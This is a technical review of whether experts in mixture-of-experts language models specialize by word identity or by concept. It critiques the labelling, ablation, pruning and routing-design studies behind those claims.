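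The variants in the middle rows were tested only on gpt-oss-20b. On that model, the last method's F1 is 0.23 higher than that of always answering "active". The word list achieves about a sixth of this improvement, the description written from the words about two fifths, and the description written from word pairs about two thirds. F1 gains are not strictly additive, but the comparison shows that a model that has seen only pairs of adjacent words can describe an expert as well as one that has seen whole passages.

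The list of 100 words is a weak test of lexical routing because it ranks words by how often the expert receives them and ignores how often they go to other experts. If "the" makes up 5 percent of a text and an expert receives one in twenty of its occurrences, which is less than an even share, the expert still receives it 2,500 times per million tokens. A technical term that occurs 100 times per million tokens, and goes to this expert 70 times, ranks far behind it. The list therefore fills up with common words that mostly go to other experts and leaves out rare words that nearly always go to this one.

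Since one match is enough for an "active" answer, such a list also raises many false alarms. If it covered half of all tokens, at least one of four randomly chosen highlighted tokens in a passage would be on it 94 percent of the time. The baseline would then almost always answer "active" and score close to 0.26, which is about what it scored.

The full table of token types described earlier, which predicts the experts for each token, gives a better estimate. In gpt-oss-20b, its score fell by more than a third between layers 4 and 12, while the 100-word list scored 0.295 and 0.278 in the same layers. The two tasks differ, but a baseline that scores nearly the same for a strongly lexical layer and a weakly lexical one cannot measure lexical specialization.

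The list's low score does count against the extreme case in which every token type always goes to the same experts. In that case, a passage without a given expert would contain none of that expert's words, so the list could never produce a false positive. With half of the expert's tokens on the list and four highlighted tokens per positive passage, the F1 would be about 0.97. Routing in gpt-oss-20b is clearly not this rigid, but the list cannot be used to distinguish strong word preferences from weak ones.

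### How the instructions shape a description

The explainer's instructions also affect whether a description sounds lexical or conceptual. Herbst and colleagues asked for a single hypothesis in one sentence. An explainer that follows this instruction will name one theme even if the expert has four, so a short label is weak evidence that the expert has one role.

Lasy and colleagues allowed several themes but told the explainer that "token identity alone is never enough" and that it should describe the context instead. Their reason was that the same word appears in passages that use the expert and in passages that don't, which is true of many words. But for an expert that receives every occurrence of "diode", the accurate description is the word itself, and the instruction discourages the explainer from writing it. They also told the scorer not to count a match based only on a shared word.

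Many of the descriptions list specific words. The description of the gpt-oss-20b expert for injuries and electronic components, for instance, lists "bruis" and "diode" alongside the themes. A scorer could recognize a passage from either the words or the themes, and the F1 score does not show which it used. To find out, researchers could score each description's words and themes separately. They could also test the themes on passages that express them in other words, such as an injury described without any of the listed terms.

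### Labels that failed

Herbst and colleagues examined five labels with unusually low scores. In at least three, the explainer had mistaken a pattern of spelling, grammar or sentence structure for a theme.

The first concerned an expert in layer 1 of OLMoE. Its label, which scored 0.38, described word endings in proper nouns, brands and technical terms. The expert actually responds to whatever follows certain word openings, such as "up", "off" and "we". Its passages included "upholstered", "Offenbach", "Wehrmacht" and "WeWork". Many words with these openings were names or technical terms, so the explainer's label described those categories instead of the openings.

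Another label, for an expert in layer 15 of OLMoE, described verbs of achievement and overcoming that follow words like "can" or "to". The expert does promote verbs in those positions, but they also include "pull", "do", "call" and "raise". The explainer had generalized from a few striking examples, such as "defeat" and "prevail". The scorer accepted no wrong passages but recognized only one positive passage in ten, which gave an F1 of 0.18.

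An expert in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B received a label about connecting words in philosophical, legal or logical statements. Its passages mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates. The label scored 0.30, and closer inspection showed that the expert was active in explanations and causal reasoning on any topic, technical or everyday. Herbst and colleagues suspect that the promoted tokens also misled the explainer, because nearly all were Chinese.

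These labels scored poorly because each was narrower than the real pattern, so some test passages did not fit it. A semantic label on a lexical expert will pass if such exceptions are rare, as happened with the expert for fragments of non-Western names. The test passages and the passages shown to the explainer came from the same set of 40, so a coincidence between a spelling and a subject was likely to appear in both.

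Many of the labels that did not fail are also lexical. In layer 25 of ERNIE-4.5, near the end of the network, one expert's label is about the letter "j", another's is about tokens that start with "An" or "an", and another's is about an uppercase "G" at the start of names. In OLMoE's layer 1, several experts have almost the same label, about fragments inside proper nouns and technical terms. If the labels are accurate, these experts must differ in some way that the labels do not mention. The case of "up" and "off" suggests that the difference may be spelling.

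### Trigger words and target words

A label can predict when an expert is active even if the expert has no influence on what the model writes. Herbst and colleagues therefore tested whether experts promote the words one would expect from their labels. They chose 10 random experts from each of layers 4, 9 and 14 of OLMoE. For each expert, a language model wrote 20 test cases from its label, and the researchers checked them by hand. Each case consists of a short text with a trigger word, on which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room".

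For each of the 600 cases, they computed the direct contribution of every expert in the layer to the target word's logit, its score as the next token:

$$A_{v \to t} = \tilde{v} \cdot u_t$$

Here $v$ is the expert's weighted output, $\tilde{v}$ is $v$ after a linear approximation of the model's final normalization step, and $u_t$ is the output embedding vector of the target word. They then ranked the 64 experts in the layer by this contribution. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight. In 80 percent of cases, the router did not select the labelled expert on control texts, which were written for other experts in the same layer.

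The "eight highest" part of this result is less demanding than it sounds. OLMoE activates 8 of 64 experts and the other 56 contribute exactly 0, so any active expert that raises the target's logit at all ranks among the top eight. The control figure is also close to what chance would produce. An expert with an even load is inactive for 87.5 percent of tokens, so one that is inactive for 80 percent of control texts is active more often than average. However, the router usually selected the expert on texts written to fit its label, far more often than one time in eight, which is good evidence that the labels describe something real about when the router selects an expert.

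The test results are weaker evidence that the labels identify the right concepts. The test texts for the expert on non-Western names include "The heavy traffic in Dhaka, Bangladesh" and a sentence about Narendra Modi. An expert that detected only spellings would also respond to these texts, and the control texts differ from them in vocabulary as well as in subject.

One test case for the expert on role-playing games is "The boss has a high resistance to physical", with "damage" as the target. Replacing "boss" with "bridge" would remove the gaming context but keep the last words and the target. If the expert still contributed as much, it would depend more on the phrase "physical damage" than on games.

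Herbst and colleagues call this test causal, but it only splits up a score that the model has already computed, without removing any expert or changing any output. It also counts only the direct path from the expert to the final prediction. An expert in layer 4 of a 16-layer model may have most of its influence through later layers that transform its output, and $A_{v \to t}$ does not include this influence.

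### Blocking or rewriting single experts

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* reports direct interventions on a small model of 76 to 84 million parameters. Each of its 8,192 experts reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along one direction, so a single vector determines which words an expert can promote. The researchers labelled each expert by the ten words its vector promoted most. On manual inspection, all ten words belonged to one category for about 15 percent of experts. Another 65 percent were moderately polysemantic, even though this design should make experts as simple as possible.

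They then blocked one expert at a time in each of four categories and measured how much the probability of that category's words changed.

| Category of the blocked expert | Change in probability of the category's words | Change when a random expert is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Time ("before", "after") | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse connectives ("moreover") | −0.4% | 0.0% |

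Two labels led to correct predictions. The labels for numbers and discourse connectives scored zero, which the paper attributes to test prompts on which the router rarely selected those two experts. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves both labels without support from this test. In a separate experiment, the researchers pushed the router towards chosen experts, including those for numbers, and the matching words became more likely.

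The random control is also too easy to beat. A layer has 1,024 experts and uses at most about a dozen for a token, so a random expert is inactive for nearly 99 percent of tokens, and blocking it then changes nothing. A fairer control would be another expert that the router selected with a similar weight on the same prompt.

Another intervention replaced the output vector of the expert for places. The probability of place words fell by 45.8 percent on relevant prompts and did not change on control prompts. This effect was about twice as large as the effect of blocking the expert, possibly because the router fills a blocked expert's slot with the next-ranked expert, whereas an expert whose output vector is replaced keeps its slot.

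These results show that the experts for time and places affect the words in those categories. But each label came from a list of words, and the outcome was the probability of words from the same category. An expert that adds a vector pointing towards "before" and "after" will make those words more likely whenever it is active, and removing it will make them less likely, whether or not it has anything to do with the concept of time. A test of the concept would check whether removing the expert also makes the model worse at tracking the order of events when it has to express that order with verb tenses or dates.

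*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) uses a better control. It takes questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and uses the difference to find experts that matter for one fact. Deactivating these experts often made the model lose the answer, though far from always. Deactivating the same number of random experts also did noticeable damage, and deactivating experts chosen for a different question was only 2 to 3 percentage points more harmful than the random choice.

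This result makes it unlikely that the method simply finds experts that every question needs, but it does not show that each chosen expert holds only one fact. The paper suggests that several unrelated pieces of knowledge may share an expert. Removing that expert for one question would then harm performance on some other questions, but not most.

### What the damage from a removal can prove

A model getting worse at code without an expert does not show that the expert is for code, although many arguments for domain experts rely on this inference. The invented four-word corpus shows why. Its code consists mostly of "{" and "return", and its prose mostly of "the" and "and". The word router sends "{" and "return" to expert A in any text, while the domain router sends all code to A. Suppose removing A raises the prediction error by 1 bit on every token A would have processed and leaves the error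 on other tokens unchanged.

| Tokens measured | Rise in error, word router | Rise in error, domain router |
|---|---|---|
| All code | 0.8 | 1 |
| All prose | 0.2 | 0 |
| "return" in code | 1 | 1 |
| "return" in prose | 1 | 0 |
| "the" in code | 0 | 1 |
| "the" in prose | 0 | 0 |

Under the word router, A responds to two words, but removing it does four times as much damage to code as to prose. A researcher who measured only the first two rows would therefore have what looks like strong evidence that A is a code expert. To tell the routers apart, the researcher has to compare the same word in both domains. Under the word router, removing A damages predictions of "return" equally in code and prose, whereas under the domain router it damages predictions of every word in code and none in prose. This comparison holds the word constant, as conditional mutual information does, but applies to interventions.

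Real models are more complicated because removing an expert on one token also changes the information available to later tokens and layers. Researchers would therefore have to match passages for position and surrounding words as well.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an expert needed for one domain does nothing else. Suppose a researcher removed the expert in gpt-oss-20b whose themes range from injuries to electronic components. If the researcher tested only medical questions, any drop in performance would make it look like a medical expert, while a test on circuit diagrams could make it look like an electronics expert. Lasy and colleagues raise this objection to several findings of domain specialization, arguing that these results show an expert participates in a task or language, but not that it does nothing else.

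### Removing half of the experts

Pruning studies remove many experts at once to make a model smaller. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) score each expert by its router weights and the size of its outputs, much as Herbst and colleagues rank passages, and remove the lowest-scoring experts. They report almost no loss in code generation after removing half the experts from two very large open models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2.

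The result shows that these models can write code without half of their experts, which may be all that a developer who wants a smaller coding model needs to know. It does not show that the remaining experts specialize in code and the removed ones in other subjects, because a lexical router could produce the same outcome. For example, one expert in OLMoE receives many letters from outside the Latin alphabet. A developer could probably remove it from a coding model with little loss, whether or not it had learned anything about a subject, because programs rarely contain such letters. Redundancy could also explain the result, if several experts do similar work and the remaining ones can take over.

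Researchers could separate these explanations by testing the pruned model on words common in code when they appear in other kinds of text, and on ordinary English inside programs. If pruning kept the experts used for words common in code, the model should still predict "return" well in a story about a journey, but do worse on plain English comments in a program. If pruning kept experts for the subject of programming, the results should be reversed.

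The expert may also not be the right unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues pruned neurons instead, keeping one set that served several domains and removing the rest from every expert. This preserved the model's abilities better than another neuron-pruning method and was competitive with removing whole experts. If removing neurons from every expert works about as well as removing whole experts, the success of expert pruning is weak evidence that the boundaries between experts are also boundaries between subjects.

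*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) is the most direct test of that idea on a large model, intervening on one with 218 billion parameters. The researchers registered their plan before the experiment, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They varied the text corpus, the metric and the statistical threshold, and compared the experts of interest with matched random ones. According to the paper's subtitle, apparent expert modularity "mostly dissolves" under this test. The researchers also cite Engmann and colleagues (2026), who found that no metric based on observed routing predicts how much damage removing an expert will do. If that holds generally, high lift or low label entropy cannot be used to identify which experts a model needs.

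A missing effect is also hard to interpret. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* repeats a warning from earlier work that removal tests miss many real functions in redundant networks. If two experts can each close brackets alone, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher might conclude that neither handles brackets. Athmaram and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they removed single experts. Removing experts in pairs would expose such cases, but a layer of 64 experts has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three, and the second expert may be in another layer.

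## Models trained to have specialized experts, and the tests they report

The developers of most models described so far wanted accurate prediction using little compute, and other researchers looked for specialization afterwards. A few groups instead design or train models to make their parts interpretable, and report tests of whether they are. An expert that recognized only individual words could have passed many of these tests.

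### Building 262,144 experts from 1,024 parts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monet* that ordinary mixtures have too few experts, so each has to cover unrelated topics. They gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing separate weights for each expert would normally take far too much memory, about 17 billion parameters per layer in their model with 1.4 billion parameters.

Their solution is to build experts out of shared halves. An expert is a small network that first reads the hidden state $x$ into a few internal numbers and then writes an output from them. A layer stores 512 reading halves and 512 writing halves, and any reading half can combine with any writing half:

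$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j$$

Here $U_i$ and $b^1_i$ belong to reading half $i$, $V_j$ and $b^2_j$ belong to writing half $j$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. The halves form 512 × 512 = 262,144 combinations, but the layer stores only about 34 million expert parameters. A second version of the model splits each expert from left to right instead.

The experts are therefore not independent. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the results, so if it picks reading halves 3 and 32 and writing halves 7 and 49, all four combinations become active. Each expert also has one half in common with each of 1,022 others. The model reuses each routing decision for four layers in a row, so its 24 layers form six routing groups.

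Two extra losses shape the routing. One encourages the router to use the halves evenly, and the other, the ambiguity loss, encourages it to give most of the weight to a single choice. The ambiguity loss measures the router's confidence, much like gate entropy, although Park and colleagues say that it promotes specialization. A balanced lookup table that assigned each token type to a single expert would satisfy both losses.

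### Two experts for "Bay"

Park and colleagues list the tokens with the highest routing scores for selected experts. One list contains names and abbreviations of U.S. states, such as "Va", "Nev" and the last piece of "Iowa". Another, labelled "Electromagnetism", contains only pieces of "Maxwell's" and "Einstein", so a lookup table of two surnames could have produced it.

Park and colleagues' best evidence against lexical routing is the token "Bay". One expert receives it in "Bay Area" and another in "Bayesian", and both experts belong to the same routing group. They conclude that the experts use context and domain knowledge, not just vocabulary.

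A table based on the current token alone could not give "Bay" a high score for one expert in one use and for a different expert in the other, but the example is weaker evidence that the experts follow concepts. Seven of the ten tokens listed for the "Bay Areas" expert are "Water", mostly in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". The other three are "Bay" and follow "the" or "from", while "Bay" on the "Bayesian" list follows other tokens, such as "a", "of" and "and". A router that used only the current and previous tokens could therefore have produced both lists. Testing this would take a larger sample in which the same word precedes "Bay" in both senses.

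### Removing a subject

Monet's main quantitative test is to remove the experts for one subject and check which abilities get worse. Park and colleagues sorted MMLU questions into 14 subjects. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other subject. About 32 percent of the 1,572,864 experts in the six routing groups met this condition, and the researchers treated the rest as generalists.

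A lexical expert can easily meet the condition. In the four-word corpus, the word router's expert A meets it with a ratio of four to one. History received by far the most experts. Word choice may be part of the reason, because many of MMLU's history questions quote old documents whose vocabulary differs from that of the other questions.

The table shows what happened to six of the subjects when Park and colleagues removed their experts.

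| Subject | Share of all experts removed | Change in accuracy on the subject, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| History | 7.5% | −2.1 |
| Health | 4.0% | −3.2 |
| Law | 3.0% | −0.8 |
| Biology | 2.5% | −4.7 |
| Chemistry | 1.9% | −5.5 |
| Engineering | 1.5% | −4.1 |

Across the 14 subjects, accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 points in the subject whose experts were missing and by 0.2 points in the others. The 2.7-point drop is meaningful because a model of this size answers only about 35 percent of MMLU questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Results for individual subjects are less certain. Engineering has only 145 questions, so a change of 4.1 points corresponds to six answers.

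Accuracy on other subjects serves as a control, showing that the removals did not simply damage the whole model. The experts could still be lexical, since removing experts for words such as "molar" and "oxide" would also hurt chemistry more than law. Removing chemistry experts lowered biology accuracy by 2.4 points, which could reflect either related concepts or shared vocabulary.

Park and colleagues compared Monet with OLMoE. No expert in OLMoE met the two-to-one condition, so they removed the most activated expert for each subject instead, and the damage spread across subjects. This is a harsher intervention. If the same few experts rank high in every subject, as Wang, Xu and colleagues found in OLMoE, removing the most activated one should harm all subjects.

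They repeated the experiment with CodeMonet, a version trained on code, removing the experts for one programming language at a time. They measured the share of problems the model solved in at least one of 100 attempts. Removing the Python experts lowered this share by 30.6 points for Python. For five other languages, removing the language's own experts lowered it by between 9.1 points (JavaScript) and 26.6 points (PHP). The languages not targeted lost an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points. In one example, CodeMonet was given a Python function to finish and instead wrote a shell script that started a database and a web server.

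These effects are much larger than those for exam subjects, but each language has its own keywords and punctuation. Programming languages also share many token types, including "return", "if" and "for", so they would suit a test that holds the word constant. If the Python experts received "return" in Python but not in Java, routing would depend on context, though that context might be only Python's layout.

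In a third experiment, Park and colleagues removed experts whose routing scores rose with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1 percent of experts lowered the average of the highest toxicity score per prompt from 0.795 to 0.657 on a set of difficult prompts, and average performance on eight general benchmarks did not change. Experts for swear words would produce this result. That explanation fits less well with ToxiGen, a second benchmark designed to include implicit hate speech, where removing 5.4 percent of experts lowered the hate score from 0.642 to 0.504. Experts that receive the names of frequently targeted groups could still account for some of the drop. Comparing hateful and neutral sentences about the same groups would show whether the experts respond to more than the names.

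### A layer read as one wide network

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aim for interpretable neurons instead of interpretable experts. In experiments with dense models, they found that wider layers with fewer active neurons were easier to interpret. A mixture-of-experts layer has both properties because it is mathematically the same as one very wide layer in which most neurons are zero. This wide layer contains the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's weight.

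Their model, MoE-X, makes two changes to increase this sparsity. The experts use the ReLU function, which sets all negative activations to zero, and the router picks the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons. To avoid running every expert, it treats the weights of each expert as draws from a normal distribution. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation that this implies for the inputs to expert $j$'s neurons on a given token, the expected share of active neurons is

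$$P(\text{active}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A ratio of 0 predicts that half of the neurons will be active, and a ratio of −1 predicts 16 percent. This rule does not refer to subjects or words. Any theme that an expert has is a by-product.

Yang and colleagues tested interpretability on chess. They trained small models on written records of games, one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. The properties to detect were statements such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 pieces on each of 64 squares, or 768 in total. For each property $g$ they looked for the neuron $f$ and activation threshold $t$ that detected it best, and averaged the F1 scores:

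$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{768}\sum_{g} \max_{f,\,t} F_1(f, t;\, g)$$

A second score, reconstruction, measures how well the whole board can be recovered by combining the neurons that detect a property with at least 95 percent precision.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |
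| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

A neuron that responded only to the current character would do badly on this test, because the position of the pieces depends on all previous moves. The test therefore controls well for lexical specialization, unlike most tests on ordinary text. However, even an uninformative neuron can score above zero. Many pieces stay on their starting squares for much of a game, and a neuron that always fired would score 0.89 on a property that is true in 80 percent of positions. Scores for a network with random weights would show how much of the coverage comes from such properties.

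The comparison also favours models with more neurons. Yang and colleagues matched the number of active parameters, which gave the dense model 4,096 candidate neurons and MoE-X 16,384. The maximum score tends to rise with the number of candidates, even if the typical neuron is no cleaner. However, the Monet models scored below the dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because Monet's experts share parts and cannot act independently. They tested small chess models, so the result is weak evidence about Monet's experts in English text.

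ReLU raised the reconstruction score more than the new routing rule did. An ordinary mixture scored 0.734, which rose to 0.829 with ReLU alone and to 0.740 with the new router alone. Starting from a trained dense model also mattered, since MoE-X trained from scratch reached only 0.657. Copying one dense network into every expert may have hindered the specialization of experts in Mixtral, but this is compatible with MoE-X, where the copying went along with more interpretable individual neurons.

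For ordinary text, Yang and colleagues used an explainer model to describe 1,000 random neurons and a scorer model to test the descriptions. For each neuron, they used 100 activating passages, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations, and 100 others. The smaller MoE-X model scored as well as a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2, and the larger one scored higher.

Lexical neurons can pass this test, and many probably did. Of the 15 descriptions in the paper's appendix, about 13 concern the written form of text, such as ellipses, hashtags, contractions and currency symbols before numbers. The list also shows that an expert can lack a single theme even when each of its neurons has one. In expert 2, one neuron responds to times of day, another to hyphenated words and a third to repeated punctuation marks.

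### Experts with anchors

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, changed only the way in which the router computes its scores. Each expert $i$ has a learned vector $a_i$, called a semantic anchor, and its score for a token with hidden state $h$ is

$$r_i = \tau\,\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert a_i\rVert}$$

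where $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so their lengths no longer matter. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that anyone can trace a routing decision to the similarity between a token and an anchor. An ordinary router also multiplies the hidden state by one vector per expert, so the gain is limited. A high similarity also leaves open whether it comes from the meaning of the token or from its identity.

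One study trained models with four layers of 256 experts on Wikipedia text and measured specialization with two scores, internal cohesion and external purity. Both are defined in almost the same way, as the average pairwise cosine similarity of an expert's top 20 tokens, using vectors from a separate embedding model. The two scores differ in value, so the calculations must differ in some way that the definitions leave out.

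Both scores depend only on a list of words without their context. A lookup table that sent "most", "best", "largest" and "highest" to one expert would score well. The imagined conceptual expert for heart problems would score worse, because words such as "attack" and "tightened" have little in common outside a medical text.

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the anchors with an ordinary linear router under two training schedules. In one, the router used one expert per token at first and four later. In the other, it started with two.

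| Router | Experts per token | Perplexity | Internal cohesion | External purity | Vocabulary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, then 4 | 12.45 | 0.250 | 0.361 | 0.366 |
| Anchors | 1, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.232 | 0.362 | 0.330 |
| Linear | 2, then 4 | 12.57 | 0.240 | 0.325 | 0.416 |
| Anchors | 2, then 4 | 12.52 | 0.219 | 0.326 | 0.384 |

The last column is a normalized form of vocabulary concentration, so lower values mean a narrower vocabulary. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that the training recipe, not the routing function, produces the specialization. External purity fits this conclusion well, since it changes by about 0.036 with the schedule and by 0.001 with the router. Internal cohesion does not fit, since it changes by about 0.02 with the router and only about 0.01 with the schedule. The recipe also includes a loss that keeps each expert's use between a floor and a ceiling,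 but all four models in the table used it, so the table is evidence about the schedule and not the whole recipe.

According to the paper, layer 0 follows spelling and word pieces, while layer 1 mixes themes, such as weather and education, with grammatical groups, such as possessives and superlatives. It describes layer 2 as handling structure and transitions, and layer 3 as separating abstract meanings and tenses. This resembles the shift from token to context in larger models, but the evidence consists of token lists. For example, the education expert in layer 1 receives "school", "football", "students" and "college", and a fixed table mapping tokens to experts could route them the same way. In one example from layer 0, the expert for names of months was also the second choice for "positive".

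Ternovtsii and Bilak also report a "monosemanticity measure", the normalized mutual information between token types and experts. It is 0.515 with anchors and 0.512 with the linear router. This measures how much the token type determines the expert, which is lexical specialization. A hash layer would get the highest possible value for its number of experts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak then gave three language models, acting as judges, the ten tokens most characteristic of each expert and asked how coherent the tokens were. The judges classed 44 to 54 percent of the experts as syntactic, 18 to 37 percent as semantic and the rest as mixed. Ternovtsii and Bilak take this as a reason to be cautious about monosemanticity scores in general. Even the semantic group may be lexical, because the judges were given the tokens without their contexts. Experts with a more concentrated vocabulary scored higher,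 while internal cohesion hardly predicted the scores.

One of their tests does use context. They placed 100 words, each made of two to five tokens, in ten different sentences and measured how often a word's tokens went to the same expert. The score was 0.453 with anchors and 0.443 with the linear router, against a stated chance level of 0.004. That chance level may be too low. If the score is the share of a word's tokens in the largest group, a two-token word cannot score below 0.5. Made-up words served as a control, which helps separate the effect of familiarity from that of closeness in the text, but the test doesn't measure whether different words for one concept share an expert.

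### What more experts do to the scores

Adding experts can improve the usual scores without changing what the router responds to. Suppose a router sends each token to one expert based only on its token type. With 50,000 token types, 64 experts would average about 780 types each, and 8,192 experts would average about six. With 262,144 experts, there would be about five experts for every type. An expert that receives a single word would look perfectly monosemantic, because its vocabulary entropy is 0 and a dictionary with one feature per word would assign it one feature.

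There is a general limit behind this. For any router with $N$ experts and one expert per token, the average vocabulary entropy of the experts, weighted by their load, satisfies

$$H(V \mid E) \ge H(V) - \log_2 N$$

so each doubling of the number of experts can lower the entropy by one more bit. A router can only reach the limit if the word determines the expert.

Scores based on subjects can rise in the same way. In the four-word corpus, suppose the router randomly assigns two words to each of two experts. Of the three possible pairings, one puts "{" with "return" and gives a mutual information between expert and domain of 0.278 bits. The other two mix a code word with a prose word in each expert and give 0, so the average is 0.093 bits. With four experts, each word has its own, and the mutual information is always 0.278 bits. All four experts would also meet Monet's two-to-one condition.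 The average score triples even though the router still ignores context and the conditional mutual information is 0 in every case.

Either a finer sorting of concepts or a finer sorting of words could therefore explain why OLMoE has no subject experts by this condition and Monet has hundreds of thousands. A third possible explanation is the superposed specialization that Lasy and colleagues propose, in which each expert would handle fewer unrelated features if there were more experts. Once a model has more than one expert per word, its router can start to split a word by context, as with "Bay", but it can also split it by the previous token.

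Having many experts also makes the control harder to compute. For the earlier example of 10,000 token types, ten domains and ten million tokens, the bias formula gives about 1,700 bits with 262,144 experts, but the true value cannot exceed 3.3 bits. The approximation fails because the sample lacks nearly every combination of word, expert and domain. Researchers would have to compare predictions on new documents instead.

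Some scores do not respond to the number of experts. When Ternovtsii and Bilak doubled it from 128 to 256, external purity went from 0.362 to 0.363 under one schedule and from 0.329 to 0.328 under another. Internal cohesion rose in one case and fell in two. Both scores use only an expert's top 20 tokens, so they hardly depend on whether the expert receives 100 or 230 other types.

The number of experts a model uses per token matters separately from its total number of experts. Herbst and colleagues found that neurons inside experts respond more cleanly to one concept when the model uses fewer experts per token, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' argument for sparsity.

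### Meanings carried by pairs of experts

*Interpretable by Construction*, a status report on the forum LessWrong, describes a project that builds on Monet and a related design. The model has pools of very small experts, and each expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes one. The pools clustered around domains such as code, biomedical text and academic citations without any labels in training. These domains differ strongly in vocabulary, and the report describes no test that holds the words constant.

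The developer does not yet claim to have interpretable experts. The report lists three things that remain to be shown: that single experts are monosemantic, that their functions explain what the model does, and that the design works at scale. The largest experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and ran for less than a day on one or two processors. The report also distinguishes between which tokens activate an expert and what the expert computes, similar to the distinction between routing and functional specialization in OLMoE.

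A commenter pointed out that any model with many small experts could store extra meanings in combinations of experts, which descriptions of the individual experts would miss. For example, one expert active alone might mean "dog", another active alone might mean "cat", and both together might mean "bird". In this model, up to 12 experts per layer can be active for a token, which allows many combinations.

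The developer proposed checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, reasoning that monosemantic experts should be independent. That expectation is too strict, because hospitals and nurses occur in the same texts, so even perfect experts for the two concepts would often be active together. A better check would collect the tokens on which both experts are active and test whether the two descriptions together account for them. In this example, they would account for tokens about nurses in hospitals but not for tokens about birds.
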